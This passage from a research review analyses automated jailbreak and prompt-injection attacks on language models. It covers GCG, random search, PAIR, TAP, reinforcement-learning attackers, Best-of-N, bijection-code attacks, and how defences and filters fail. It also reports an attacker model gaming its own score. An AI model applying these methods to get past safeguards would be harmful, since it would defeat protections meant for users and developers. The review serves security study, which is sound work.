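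Claims about the separate parts, however, are worth stating because they can be wrong. In the toy search, a new starting point turned failure into success with the same goal and operation. Replacing the loss with a yes-or-no judge, and changing nothing else, removed the guidance. A researcher can compare real attacks in the same way, by changing one part and keeping the others fixed.

Such a comparison also needs a fixed search budget, which Lin and colleagues don't include among their three parts. The lopsided comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised had no fixed budget.

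The parts are also less independent than the framing suggests. GCG needs a goal with a gradient, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't have, and white-box access to the target or a similar model. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates, needs only their scores. Lin and colleagues expect that separating the parts will make many new designs possible, but some combinations can't work without changes, and only experiments can show which of the others work well.

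The mathematical results also give little support to treating prompt writing as a search problem. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompt by sampling rather than searching. The power law follows from independent attempts at tasks of unequal difficulty, and Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when models attempted mathematics problems. Biroli explicitly excludes methods such as GCG and PAIR, which use earlier attempts to choose the next one. A theory of those methods would have to describe how the loss varies between neighbouring prompts, and so how often a search gets stuck and how many restarts it needs.

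## Experiments with automatic search methods

Most automatic attacks repeat the same loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the most promising and updates whatever produces the next batch. The paper uses these steps to describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, other kinds of search and even manual attacks. Scoring corresponds to the search goal of Lin and colleagues, and the other three steps together make up the search operation. Separating the steps helps because similar methods can update different things. For example, a genetic algorithm updates its pool of prompts, while a reinforcement-learning attack updates the weights of the model that writes them.

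The main families also differ in what they need from the target.

| Family | How it proposes candidates | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps (GCG) | Swaps tokens that the gradient suggests | Weights |
| Random search | Changes tokens at random | Token probabilities |
| Genetic recombination | Mixes and mutates the best prompts so far | A score for each prompt |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | An attacker model revises its last prompt | Responses |
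| Tree search (TAP) | An attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt | Responses |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes prompts and trains on their scores | Responses, sometimes probabilities |
| Best-of-N | Varies one prompt at random and ignores past failures | Responses |

Most of these methods date from 2023 or 2024, and their best-known results come from tests on models that developers have since replaced. Those results help explain how the methods work, but tests on newer models are a better guide to which methods are still effective.

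### Swapping tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. At each step, GCG shortlists and tests token swaps as described in the previous section, then makes the best swap it has tested, even if that swap raises the loss a little. It can therefore escape some of the dead ends that trapped the greedy search for "Pancakes". A standard run computes the loss of about 256,000 candidates.

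To find one suffix for many requests, GCG adds up their losses and includes a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests to Llama 2 7B also worked on 84% of 100 new requests. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

They also compared GCG with an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in the suffix and tests swaps only there. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% of the new requests. This is a fairly clean test of how a search proposes swaps, and it shows that a small change there can matter a great deal. GCG's advantage depended on the goal. When any compliant answer to a single request would do, GCG succeeded 56% of the time and AutoPrompt 45%. When Llama 2 had to produce one exact string, the figures were 57% and 3%.

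Reported success rates for GCG on the next generation of models vary between papers. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded 35% of the time on Llama 3 8B, while *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports only 9%. Both teams used the HarmBench judge. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a system prompt that stressed safety, which may explain much of the gap. The two teams also tested different sets of requests.

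Random search does not need gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) put each request into a handwritten template and add a suffix. Their program randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes a compliant first word more likely. It tries up to 10,000 changes per run and can restart up to ten times, though one run is usually enough.

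They added the attack's components one at a time and tested each version on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave it the top score. The template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the ASR to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. This last step changed only the starting point, which had also determined whether the toy search succeeded. It took some extra computation because the program first had to find suffixes that worked on the easier requests.

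The method also did well on somewhat newer open models, reaching an ASR of 97% on Llama 3.1 8B in tests by Boreiko and colleagues. Its main limit is that it needs access to token probabilities. These were not available for the Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, so the search could not run on them directly.

GCG's gradients seem to help on some tasks and not on others. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, with prompt injections in the emails and messages it read as an agent. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. In a similar test of jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B, however, Geisler and colleagues found that random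 swaps consistently did worst.

### Recombining and rewriting prompts

Genetic methods work on a population of prompts. AutoDAN, the best-known example, scores each prompt by its loss, which requires access to the target model's probabilities. It then exchanges pieces of text between the best prompts and alters some of the results. The prompts remain readable. Boreiko and colleagues found that AutoDAN succeeded 67% of the time on Vicuna 13B, an open model with weak safety training, but only 1% on Llama 2 7B and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Recombination can only rearrange text already in the population, so an attack on a strong target may succeed only if one of the alterations happens to help.

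Nasr and colleagues used a language model to mutate the prompts, giving it a selection of earlier prompts with their scores and the target's responses. This version succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences they tested, including a commercial filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. They compared two evolutionary algorithms and doubted that the choice between them mattered much, but feedback mattered more. They had a second model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 because, they note, a yes-or-no score would in effect have reduced the method to random search, as in the toy example.

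PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) makes a single sequence of attempts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker model then reads the whole exchange and tries again. The title of the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR describes jailbreaking "in twenty queries", far fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by following several lines of attack at once. Suppose a tester wants a pancake recipe and keeps the two best prompts at each stage. The attacker model writes three revisions of each, for a total of six. TAP discards any that are no longer about pancakes, sends the rest to the assistant and keeps the two whose responses score highest. Five rounds use at most 30 queries. If one line of attack fails, the search can continue from the other.

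PAIR and TAP had modest results on Llama 2 7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues collected success rates from earlier papers of 10% for PAIR, 4% for TAP and 54% for GCG, though these come from different research teams. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 41% for PAIR and 43% for TAP on GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, compared with 16% for plain requests. Both methods scored zero on GPT-5.

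That zero may overstate GPT-5's own resistance, because the test measured the model together with a separate filter on its output. Lian and colleagues reached GPT-5 through a service that applies this filter, and in many of their own attacks, the model began to answer before the filter blocked the response.

Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injection with TAP still sometimes succeeded against GPT-5. They also used GPT-5 as the attacker model, and counted an attack as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's task. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B. When they counted a task as broken if any of four independent attempts succeeded, TAP broke 30% of the tasks on GPT-5.

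TAP did this with an unreliable score. When its judge reported a success on Qwen3-4B, the agent had carried out the task only 52% of the time. The judge never missed a real success, so it did not reject working prompts, but the search must have wasted some effort on prompts that the judge wrongly scored as successes.

### Training the attacker model

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model learns only from the text of the current conversation. Reinforcement learning methods also adjust the attacker model's weights so that it writes more prompts like those that scored well. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker model five attempts per session, each informed by the last, and ran 32 separate sessions per request. The algorithm then compares the sessions and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

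This attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against the Circuit Breakers defence, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. For this defence, the score combined a harmfulness classifier's output with the probability of a chosen harmful response. The attack therefore used the model's output probabilities here, although the method can in principle work from responses alone.

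The attacker model's score rose gradually against all but one of the defences. Against that one, the model failed almost completely at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved rapidly. A search with a small budget could have stopped before this rapid improvement and made the defence look secure.

The attacker model also learned to exploit its score. In one test it had to make the target produce a certain phrase, and it found that repeating text many times made the phrase more likely. This raised the score without measuring how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure the reported successes were real.

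### Repeated random variation

Best-of-N is the simplest of these methods. It makes random changes to a request, sends the result and repeats until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. As Biroli notes, the attacker needs no information about what happens inside the model. The attempts don't depend on each other, so the attacker can also send them all at once.

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested whether the method finds good prompts or just succeeds by chance. They sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At a normal level of randomness, text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average (46% for Claude Sonnet and 15% for Gemini Pro). Image and audio prompts were even less reliable. They conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system instead of discovering reliable prompts.

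Showing that a search method has found a better-than-average prompt requires comparing that prompt with fresh variations of the same request. If the fresh variations work 1% of the time and the previously successful prompt works 30% of the time, the method has found something better than average, though randomness is still clearly a large part of its success. With randomness set to the minimum, prompts tended to either work or fail almost every time.

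These target models date from 2024. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the first section suggest that repeated attempts still make an attack more likely to succeed on a 2026 model, though those figures are for prompt injection.

### Changing only the goal

In the previous section's invented example, a prompt made a compliant opening very likely but failed to get a recipe. Geisler and colleagues found a real case. GCG produced a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, more than a 60% chance of starting with the desired words, but the model then wrote something harmless.

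They replaced token matching with a goal based on whole responses. At each step, the program samples $k$ responses $y_i$ to the current prompt $x$, and a judge gives each a harmfulness score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The search then tries to increase:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\right)\log P(y_i\mid x)$$

The term in brackets is each response's score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the cookery assistant gives a full pancake recipe that scores 0.9, a refusal that scores 0.1 and a vague hint that scores 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The search will favour changes that make the recipe more likely and the other two responses less likely, whatever words the recipe begins with. Token matching is the special case in which the program considers only one response, the fixed opening, and always gives it the maximum score.

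With the rest of GCG essentially unchanged, the new goal raised the ASR on every model tested.

| Target | Token matching | Judged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 95% |

The attack success rate rose from 2% to 23% against a version of Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers. The goal also seems to have mattered more than the gradient, since on Llama 3 a search that proposed random swaps but chose among them using the new goal easily beat ordinary GCG.

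The same judge guided the search and scored the final results, so some of the gain could come from prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and saw no systematic problem. They also tried the new goal with a different gradient method, using one judge to guide the search and another to score the results. The goal still helped, though by less, raising the ASR from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

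A better opening can also fix much of the problem. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 GCG attempts by hand. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete or sarcastic answers replaced them, and more than 80% of attempts still failed. Zhu and colleagues kept token matching but chose openings that each model was likely to produce and usually followed with a full answer. This raised GCG's ASR on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. When they also changed the state space by searching for a whole prompt instead of a suffix, the ASR reached 80%.

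In 2026, Lian and colleagues used a search that matches meaning instead of words, so any response with the intended meaning counts as progress. It succeeded 84% of the time on average across 26 open models. A variant that searches on a separate, more compliant model reached 99.7% with a tenth of the search budget, and 18.7% on GPT-5.

Unlike the other two studies, this one does not isolate the effect of the goal, because the search operation also changed. The program builds natural-sounding prompts piece by piece instead of swapping tokens in a suffix. When Lian and colleagues varied only the size of the pieces, the ASR on GPT-5 ranged from 1.7% to 18.7%. Matching meaning may well help, but most of the success on GPT-5 depended on details of the operation.

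### Comparisons at equal budget

Comparing families of search methods requires a common measure of the resources they use. The number of queries matters most to an outsider who pays for each one and risks losing an account. But the number of queries is a poor measure of computation. In one step of PAIR, the attacker model generates a prompt, the target generates a full response and the judge evaluates it, while GCG only has to compute a loss for each candidate.

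Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests and counted the arithmetic operations each attack performed. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 13B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 82% | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| GCG | 36% | 10% | 70% | 28% |
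| AutoDAN | 1% | 2% | 67% | 22% |
| PAIR | 4% | 4% | 19% | 13% |

Random search did best both overall and for a given amount of computation. But the final figures come from different budgets, because each attack kept its own stopping rule. Random search also started with a handwritten template, while GCG started with a bare request. PAIR used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, as its attacker. The results are good evidence that the complete random search attack, including its template, beat the others, but weaker evidence that random swaps work better than gradients or rewriting.

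The experiment also tested restricting the state space. GCG and random search usually produce gibberish, which a filter can recognise because its word combinations are rare in ordinary text. A filter that accepted 99.9% of ordinary prompts stopped almost all of these attacks. But when Boreiko and colleagues confined each search to text that would pass the filter, random search still had an average success rate of 82%, and GCG 24%. The filter had blocked the prompts that the unrestricted searches found, but many other successful prompts could pass it.

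Hofer and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with rewriting well ahead of token swaps. Their TAP attack took about 0.6 hours per run and GCG about 1.5 hours on the same type of processor. Those times exclude the computation on OpenAI's servers to run GPT-5 as the attacker model. The studies also used attacker models of different quality, and one tested jailbreaks while the other tested prompt injections, so neither ranking holds for search methods in general.

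The ranking of attacks can also depend on how long they run. Lian and colleagues gave several attacks the same amount of time on one processor. After 15 seconds on Vicuna 7B, GCG had succeeded on 44% of requests and AutoDAN on about 77%. After 60 seconds, the figures were 74% and 79%. AutoDAN found most of its successes almost immediately, while GCG kept improving. A fair comparison would report success rates over a range of time limits.

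Nasr and colleagues set no tight budget because they wanted to know whether defences could be broken at all. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so the results do not rank the attack families. They used both gradients and reinforcement learning against only one defence, and these succeeded 96% and 98% of the time, respectively.

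On a selected set of prompt injection scenarios, an evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors broke every scenario. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The comparison therefore shows that people could find attacks the search missed, but not that a typical person would outperform it.

### Transfer between models

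In an early test of transfer attacks, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models of 2023. The best single suffix worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 35% of requests to GPT-4. These rates rose to 87% and 47% when an attack counted as successful if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate on Claude 2 was only 2%.

Longer searches did not always produce better attacks. The loss on the open models used in the search kept falling, but success on the commercial models rose and then declined, because the suffix had started to fit peculiarities of the open models.

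Transfer between different developers' models has since become much less reliable. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models.

| Target | Injections for one task | Injections for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
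| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Injections fitted to a single task worked better on the source model but worse on the larger Qwen models. This is consistent with what Zou and colleagues saw, since an injection that has to work in many situations can rely less on the peculiarities of one. Model size made surprisingly little difference within the Qwen family. Switching to a model from another developer made far more difference, perhaps because models from the same developer share training data and methods.

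Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four open models. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 requests, and measured how each suffix moved the model's activations relative to the refusal direction. The main quantity is the suffix push:

$$\text{push}=h(q)\cdot v-h(q,s)\cdot v$$

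Here $h(q)$ is the list of activations for the request alone, $h(q,s)$ is the list with the suffix added, and $v$ is the refusal direction. In the two-number model from the section on controlled experiments, $v$ is $(1,0)$, so only the first number affects refusal. A request for a pancake recipe gives (5, 2). One suffix changes this to (2, 2), a push of 3. Another changes it to (4, 6), which is a larger movement overall but a push of only 1, because most of the movement is at right angles to the refusal direction.

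Suffixes that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best, both to new requests and to new models. Movement at right angles to that direction mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Requests that produced a weak refusal signal without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

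Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also used these findings to modify the attack, which raised its success rate. This makes it more likely that the correlations are causal. But all four models are open and small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Treating prompt writing as a search problem cannot by itself predict whether a suffix found on one model will work on another, because the state space, search goal and search operation don't describe the second model. Two suffixes can have the same loss on the model used in the search but shift another model's activations by very different amounts. Even with the same search method, suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen transferred to Llama.

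An attacker can optimize a suffix for transfer by adding up its losses on several open models, as Zou and colleagues did. This favors suffixes that work on all of those models, but the sum leaves out the closed model's loss. Whether the suffix works on the closed model depends on how closely that model resembles the open ones.

Lian and colleagues claim to have proved that prompts with a coherent meaning will transfer between models. They argue that different models interpret coherent text in similar ways, but two models can understand a request in the same way and still differ in whether they refuse it. Readable prompts do seem to have an advantage. In their 15-second tests, AutoDAN's prompts for Vicuna 7B worked on Vicuna 13B 28% of the time, while GCG's worked 3% of the time. But their own basic method, which also produces coherent text, succeeded on only 1.7% of requests to GPT-5.

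## Experiments that vary the capability of attacker and target

The studies that ranked rewriting attacks so differently also used very different attacker models. PAIR did poorly when Boreiko and colleagues ran it with an open model from 2023, while TAP easily beat token swaps when Hofer and colleagues ran it with GPT-5. A rewriting attack's success rate depends on both the model that writes the prompts and the model that receives them.

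### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues (2025) varied the capability of both attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, testing more than 500 pairs. They used 29 targets, four attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, and 50 requests from the HarmBench collection, with up to 25 attempts at each. More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

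Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Subtracting one raw score from another would be misleading, because a model that goes from 95% to 98% has eliminated more than half of its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 53% has hardly changed. They therefore converted each score $p$, written as a fraction, to a logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

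If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap $g$ and the fitted line are:

$$g=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,g+b$$

In the published median fit, $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. When attacker and target are equally capable, $g$ is zero, so the logit of the ASR is −0.79 and the ASR is about 31%. To succeed half the time against a target that scores 80%, an attacker would need a score of about 86%.

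The table applies the same line to an attacker that stays at 89.8% while its targets improve.

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

In the third row, the attacker's logit is 2.18 and the target's is 2.94. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, which is the logit of 11%. When a target already scores this well, the odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of about 3.3 each time its error rate halves.

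The line implies that human attackers will become less effective as targets become more capable, because humans do not improve as fast as models do. It also implies that a model kept in service for years will become easier to jailbreak, because better attacker models will keep appearing.

Success correlated especially strongly with the attacker's scores in social science subjects. Panfilov and colleagues therefore urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. That seems sensible, but the correlation is fairly weak evidence that persuasion makes an attacker effective. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in other subjects too, and a multiple-choice exam does not test whether a model can persuade anyone.

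They also found that a better judge improved the selection of prompts but not the prompts. Suppose an attacker model writes 25 prompts for a pancake recipe and two of them work. A poor judge may pick one of the other 23 and a good judge will pick one of the two, but neither judge increases the number of prompts that work. In the experiment by Geisler and colleagues, by contrast, a better search goal greatly improved GCG. GCG uses its score to choose every token swap, so a better score changes which prompts the search tries. A rewriting attack makes far fewer attempts and may be limited by what the attacker model can write.

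### How far to trust the forecast

More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers have usually put more work into safety training. A target's exam score could therefore predict its resistance to attack even if capability doesn't cause that resistance. Four early Llama models did not fit the trend, which suggests that something besides capability matters. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, PAIR did better against Vicuna 13B than against Llama 2 7B, more likely because of Vicuna's weak safety training than because of its capability.

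Reported attack success against GPT-4o also fell between releases. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) ran TAP on the August 2024 release and succeeded about 34% of the time, whereas earlier researchers had reported 94% on an early release. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger safety tuning, although strict judging may also have lowered their figure, since people checked every response that a model had marked as unsafe. On the median line, a fall from 94% to 34% would require the target to become vastly more capable, and GPT-4o did not change that much between the two releases.

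The predicted rates also assume a particular search budget. An attacker who succeeds on 11% of requests could reach at most about 37% by running the whole search four times, so a larger budget can make up for some of the gap.

Placing people on the scale is even harder. A score of 89.8% might be reasonable for an expert taking the exam, but people can be good at getting around rules without being good at exams. They also share techniques, and in the contest Nasr and colleagues described, they found attacks as a group that the automatic search missed.

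The 2026 results for model attackers are compatible with the trend. In the prompt injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker did far better against Qwen3-4B than against GPT-5. However, those two targets differ in much more than capability, and the attacker was a model rather than a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that jailbreaks had become harder, but additional safeguards could explain that. A proper test of the forecast would have the same people spend a fixed amount of time attacking each of a series of models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training.

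### Attacks that need a capable target

Some attacks fail on weak models because the model cannot do what the attack requires. Morse code attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not hold a conversation in Morse code. Huang and colleagues built an attack called bijection learning that exploits this dependence on capability and can be adjusted to the target. The attacker invents a random code, teaches it to the target with examples in the prompt, and then sends a request in the code. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so each letter has exactly one replacement and a program can decode the answer.

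Bijection learning combines two classes in Lin and colleagues' scheme. The target has to learn the code from examples, which is in-context learning, and then respond in a form that its safety training is unlikely to have covered. The code that Yuan and colleagues invented failed in 2023, but bijection learning worked on 2024 models. The two prompts were different, so better models may not be the only reason it worked.

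A program can generate new codes indefinitely, so this is also a form of Best-of-N. The attacker can control how hard the code is by changing how many letters it replaces and how long each replacement is. The table gives attack success rates on 320 HarmBench requests. In the column for known codes, an attack counts as successful if any of 11 existing codes, such as Morse, worked.

| Target | Bijection learning | Known codes | PAIR | TAP |
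|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 34.4% |

PAIR and TAP became less effective as the Claude models became more capable, as expected from the capability gap, but bijection learning was most effective against the most capable Claude model. The larger GPT model, by contrast, was slightly more vulnerable to PAIR and TAP and slightly less vulnerable to bijection learning than the smaller one.

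Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their attack gets stronger as models become more capable. They base this on a separate comparison of several model families, using codes of varying difficulty and six attempts at each of 35 requests. When each model was tested at its most vulnerable setting, the attack succeeded most often against the most capable model in each family. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only 35 requests, a single one changes the success rate by almost three percentage points, and the larger test did not show the same order for the GPT models.

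The evidence on the code's difficulty is better. Smaller models understood and refused requests written in an easy code, but produced gibberish when the code was very hard. The attack worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty. Most model families showed this pattern, but with Google's Gemini models, the attack worked better the easier the code was.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack works by causing "computational overload". The target has to decode the request, compose an answer, encode it and judge whether the request is harmful, and they think the translation leaves too little capacity for the judgement. In support, they show that models also score lower on ordinary exam questions when they have to work in a harder code. This shows that the code makes tasks harder in general, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the model never learned to refuse in a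 code it has only just been given. An experiment could test this by leaving the harmful request in plain English and giving the model an equally demanding side task. The model should then refuse less often if overload is the cause, but not if the cause is a lack of safety training in the code.

The same paper tested filters on a system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time. A filter based on GPT-4o mini lowered this by nine percentage points and also blocked 12% of harmless requests. One based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. A filter based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself blocked no harmless requests, but it lowered the success rate by only ten percentage points and tripled the cost of running the system. Wei and colleagues had argued that a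 safeguard must be at least as capable as the model it protects. That may be necessary, but it was not enough to make this filter effective.

### How both patterns can hold

An attack succeeds only if the target can carry out what the prompt asks and does not refuse. A more capable target is more likely to be able to carry out the prompt, but also more likely to refuse if its safety training is good. The added ability can make an attack in code much more likely to succeed, but it does not help an attack in ordinary language, which even weak models understand.

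The invented figures below are for three versions of the cookery assistant. A tester asks each version for a pancake recipe in two ways, in cleverly worded English and in a letter code.

| Assistant | Success in English | Can read the code | Complies if it can read the code | Success in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 20% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Large | 8% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

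Success in English falls steadily as the assistant gets larger. Success in code first rises, because the medium assistant can usually read the code, and then falls, because the large assistant reads it so easily that its training to refuse starts to carry over to requests in code. On this account, any single code should be dangerous only for a while. This fits the results on the Claude models, where the success rate of known codes fell from 39.7% to 20.9%. Bijection learning avoids this decline by letting the attacker switch to harder codes as the target becomes more capable, at least until the target can refuse in codes it has never seen.

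The capability gap also has no obvious meaning for bijection learning, because a simple program writes the prompts and there is no attacker model whose exam score could be compared with the target's. The line that Panfilov and colleagues fitted describes attacks in which one model writes prompts to jailbreak another, so there is no reason to expect it to cover methods that do not depend on the attacker's capability.

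### Larger models without safety training

One way to separate the effects of capability and safety training is to compare models of different sizes without safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this mostly with classifiers, such as models that label an email as spam. An attack succeeded if an added string of tokens made the model change a correct label. Mislabelling spam is not a jailbreak, but each input has a correct label, so they could test models from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights without relying on a judge.

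Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another that was more than 50 times smaller. Size made no difference when models compared the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, where larger models were consistently more robust. They think the larger models had learned more from the safety training that all these models had already received. If so, the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found would depend on developers continuing to do safety training, and a very capable model without it would have no particular protection.

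The next experiment tested that kind of learning directly through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round required more.

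Larger models were also better at applying what they had learned to an unfamiliar attack. In training, the attack string was always at the end of the text. When the experimenters moved it to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less, but no model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

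$$A = c\,D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

Here $D$ is the computation used for adversarial training, $A$ is the computation the attacker needs, and $c$ is a constant for each model. With an invented value of $s=0.5$, if the defender uses four times as much computation, the attacker needs only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But the curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, so a defender who increases both model size and training might eventually gain the advantage. This prediction extrapolates from models that are small by today's standards and from a single type of defence. It also assumes that the defender knows roughly what the attack will look like, and the result for strings at the beginning shows how much that matters.

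### Giving the target more time to reason

Two models differ in many ways, so comparing them always leaves some doubt about which difference matters. With a reasoning model, an experimenter can avoid this problem by making the same model reason for longer before it answers, which leaves its weights and safety training unchanged.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They gave the models arithmetic problems along with a passage the models were told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of wrong answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking, and others used a program that revised the passage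 after each failure. Attacks usually succeeded less often when the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The same happened when a model looked up facts on a web page that contained hidden instructions.

More reasoning did not reliably help with harmful requests, because the attacker could often find a wording for which it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Suppose the cookery assistant may give recipes for crêpes but not for pancakes, and a tester asks for a thick crêpe. The assistant cannot settle this by thinking longer, because the rule does not define where a crêpe ends and a pancake begins. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a model must be able to tell instructions from other text, have a clear rule, know the rule and apply it. Their experiments show that extra reasoning can help a model apply the rule, but do not address the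 other three requirements.

This makes the arithmetic results less relevant to jailbreaks than they first appear. Many jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request as something else, which makes it hard to decide whether the rule applies. Human evaluators also struggled to agree on which responses to these requests were harmful, so some of the attacker's successes may have been answers that a reasonable person would allow.

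In some cases, the first small increases in reasoning made the attack more likely to succeed. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. This is the same pattern as in the invented table for the letter code, but within a single model. Ability helps the attacker until the model can do what the prompt asks, and helps the defender after that.

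Attackers can also target the reasoning itself, for example by trying to get the model to cut it short. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) notes that attackers can extract a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Longer reasoning may then reveal material that the model would have left out of its answer.

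## Benchmarks and the rival classifications behind them

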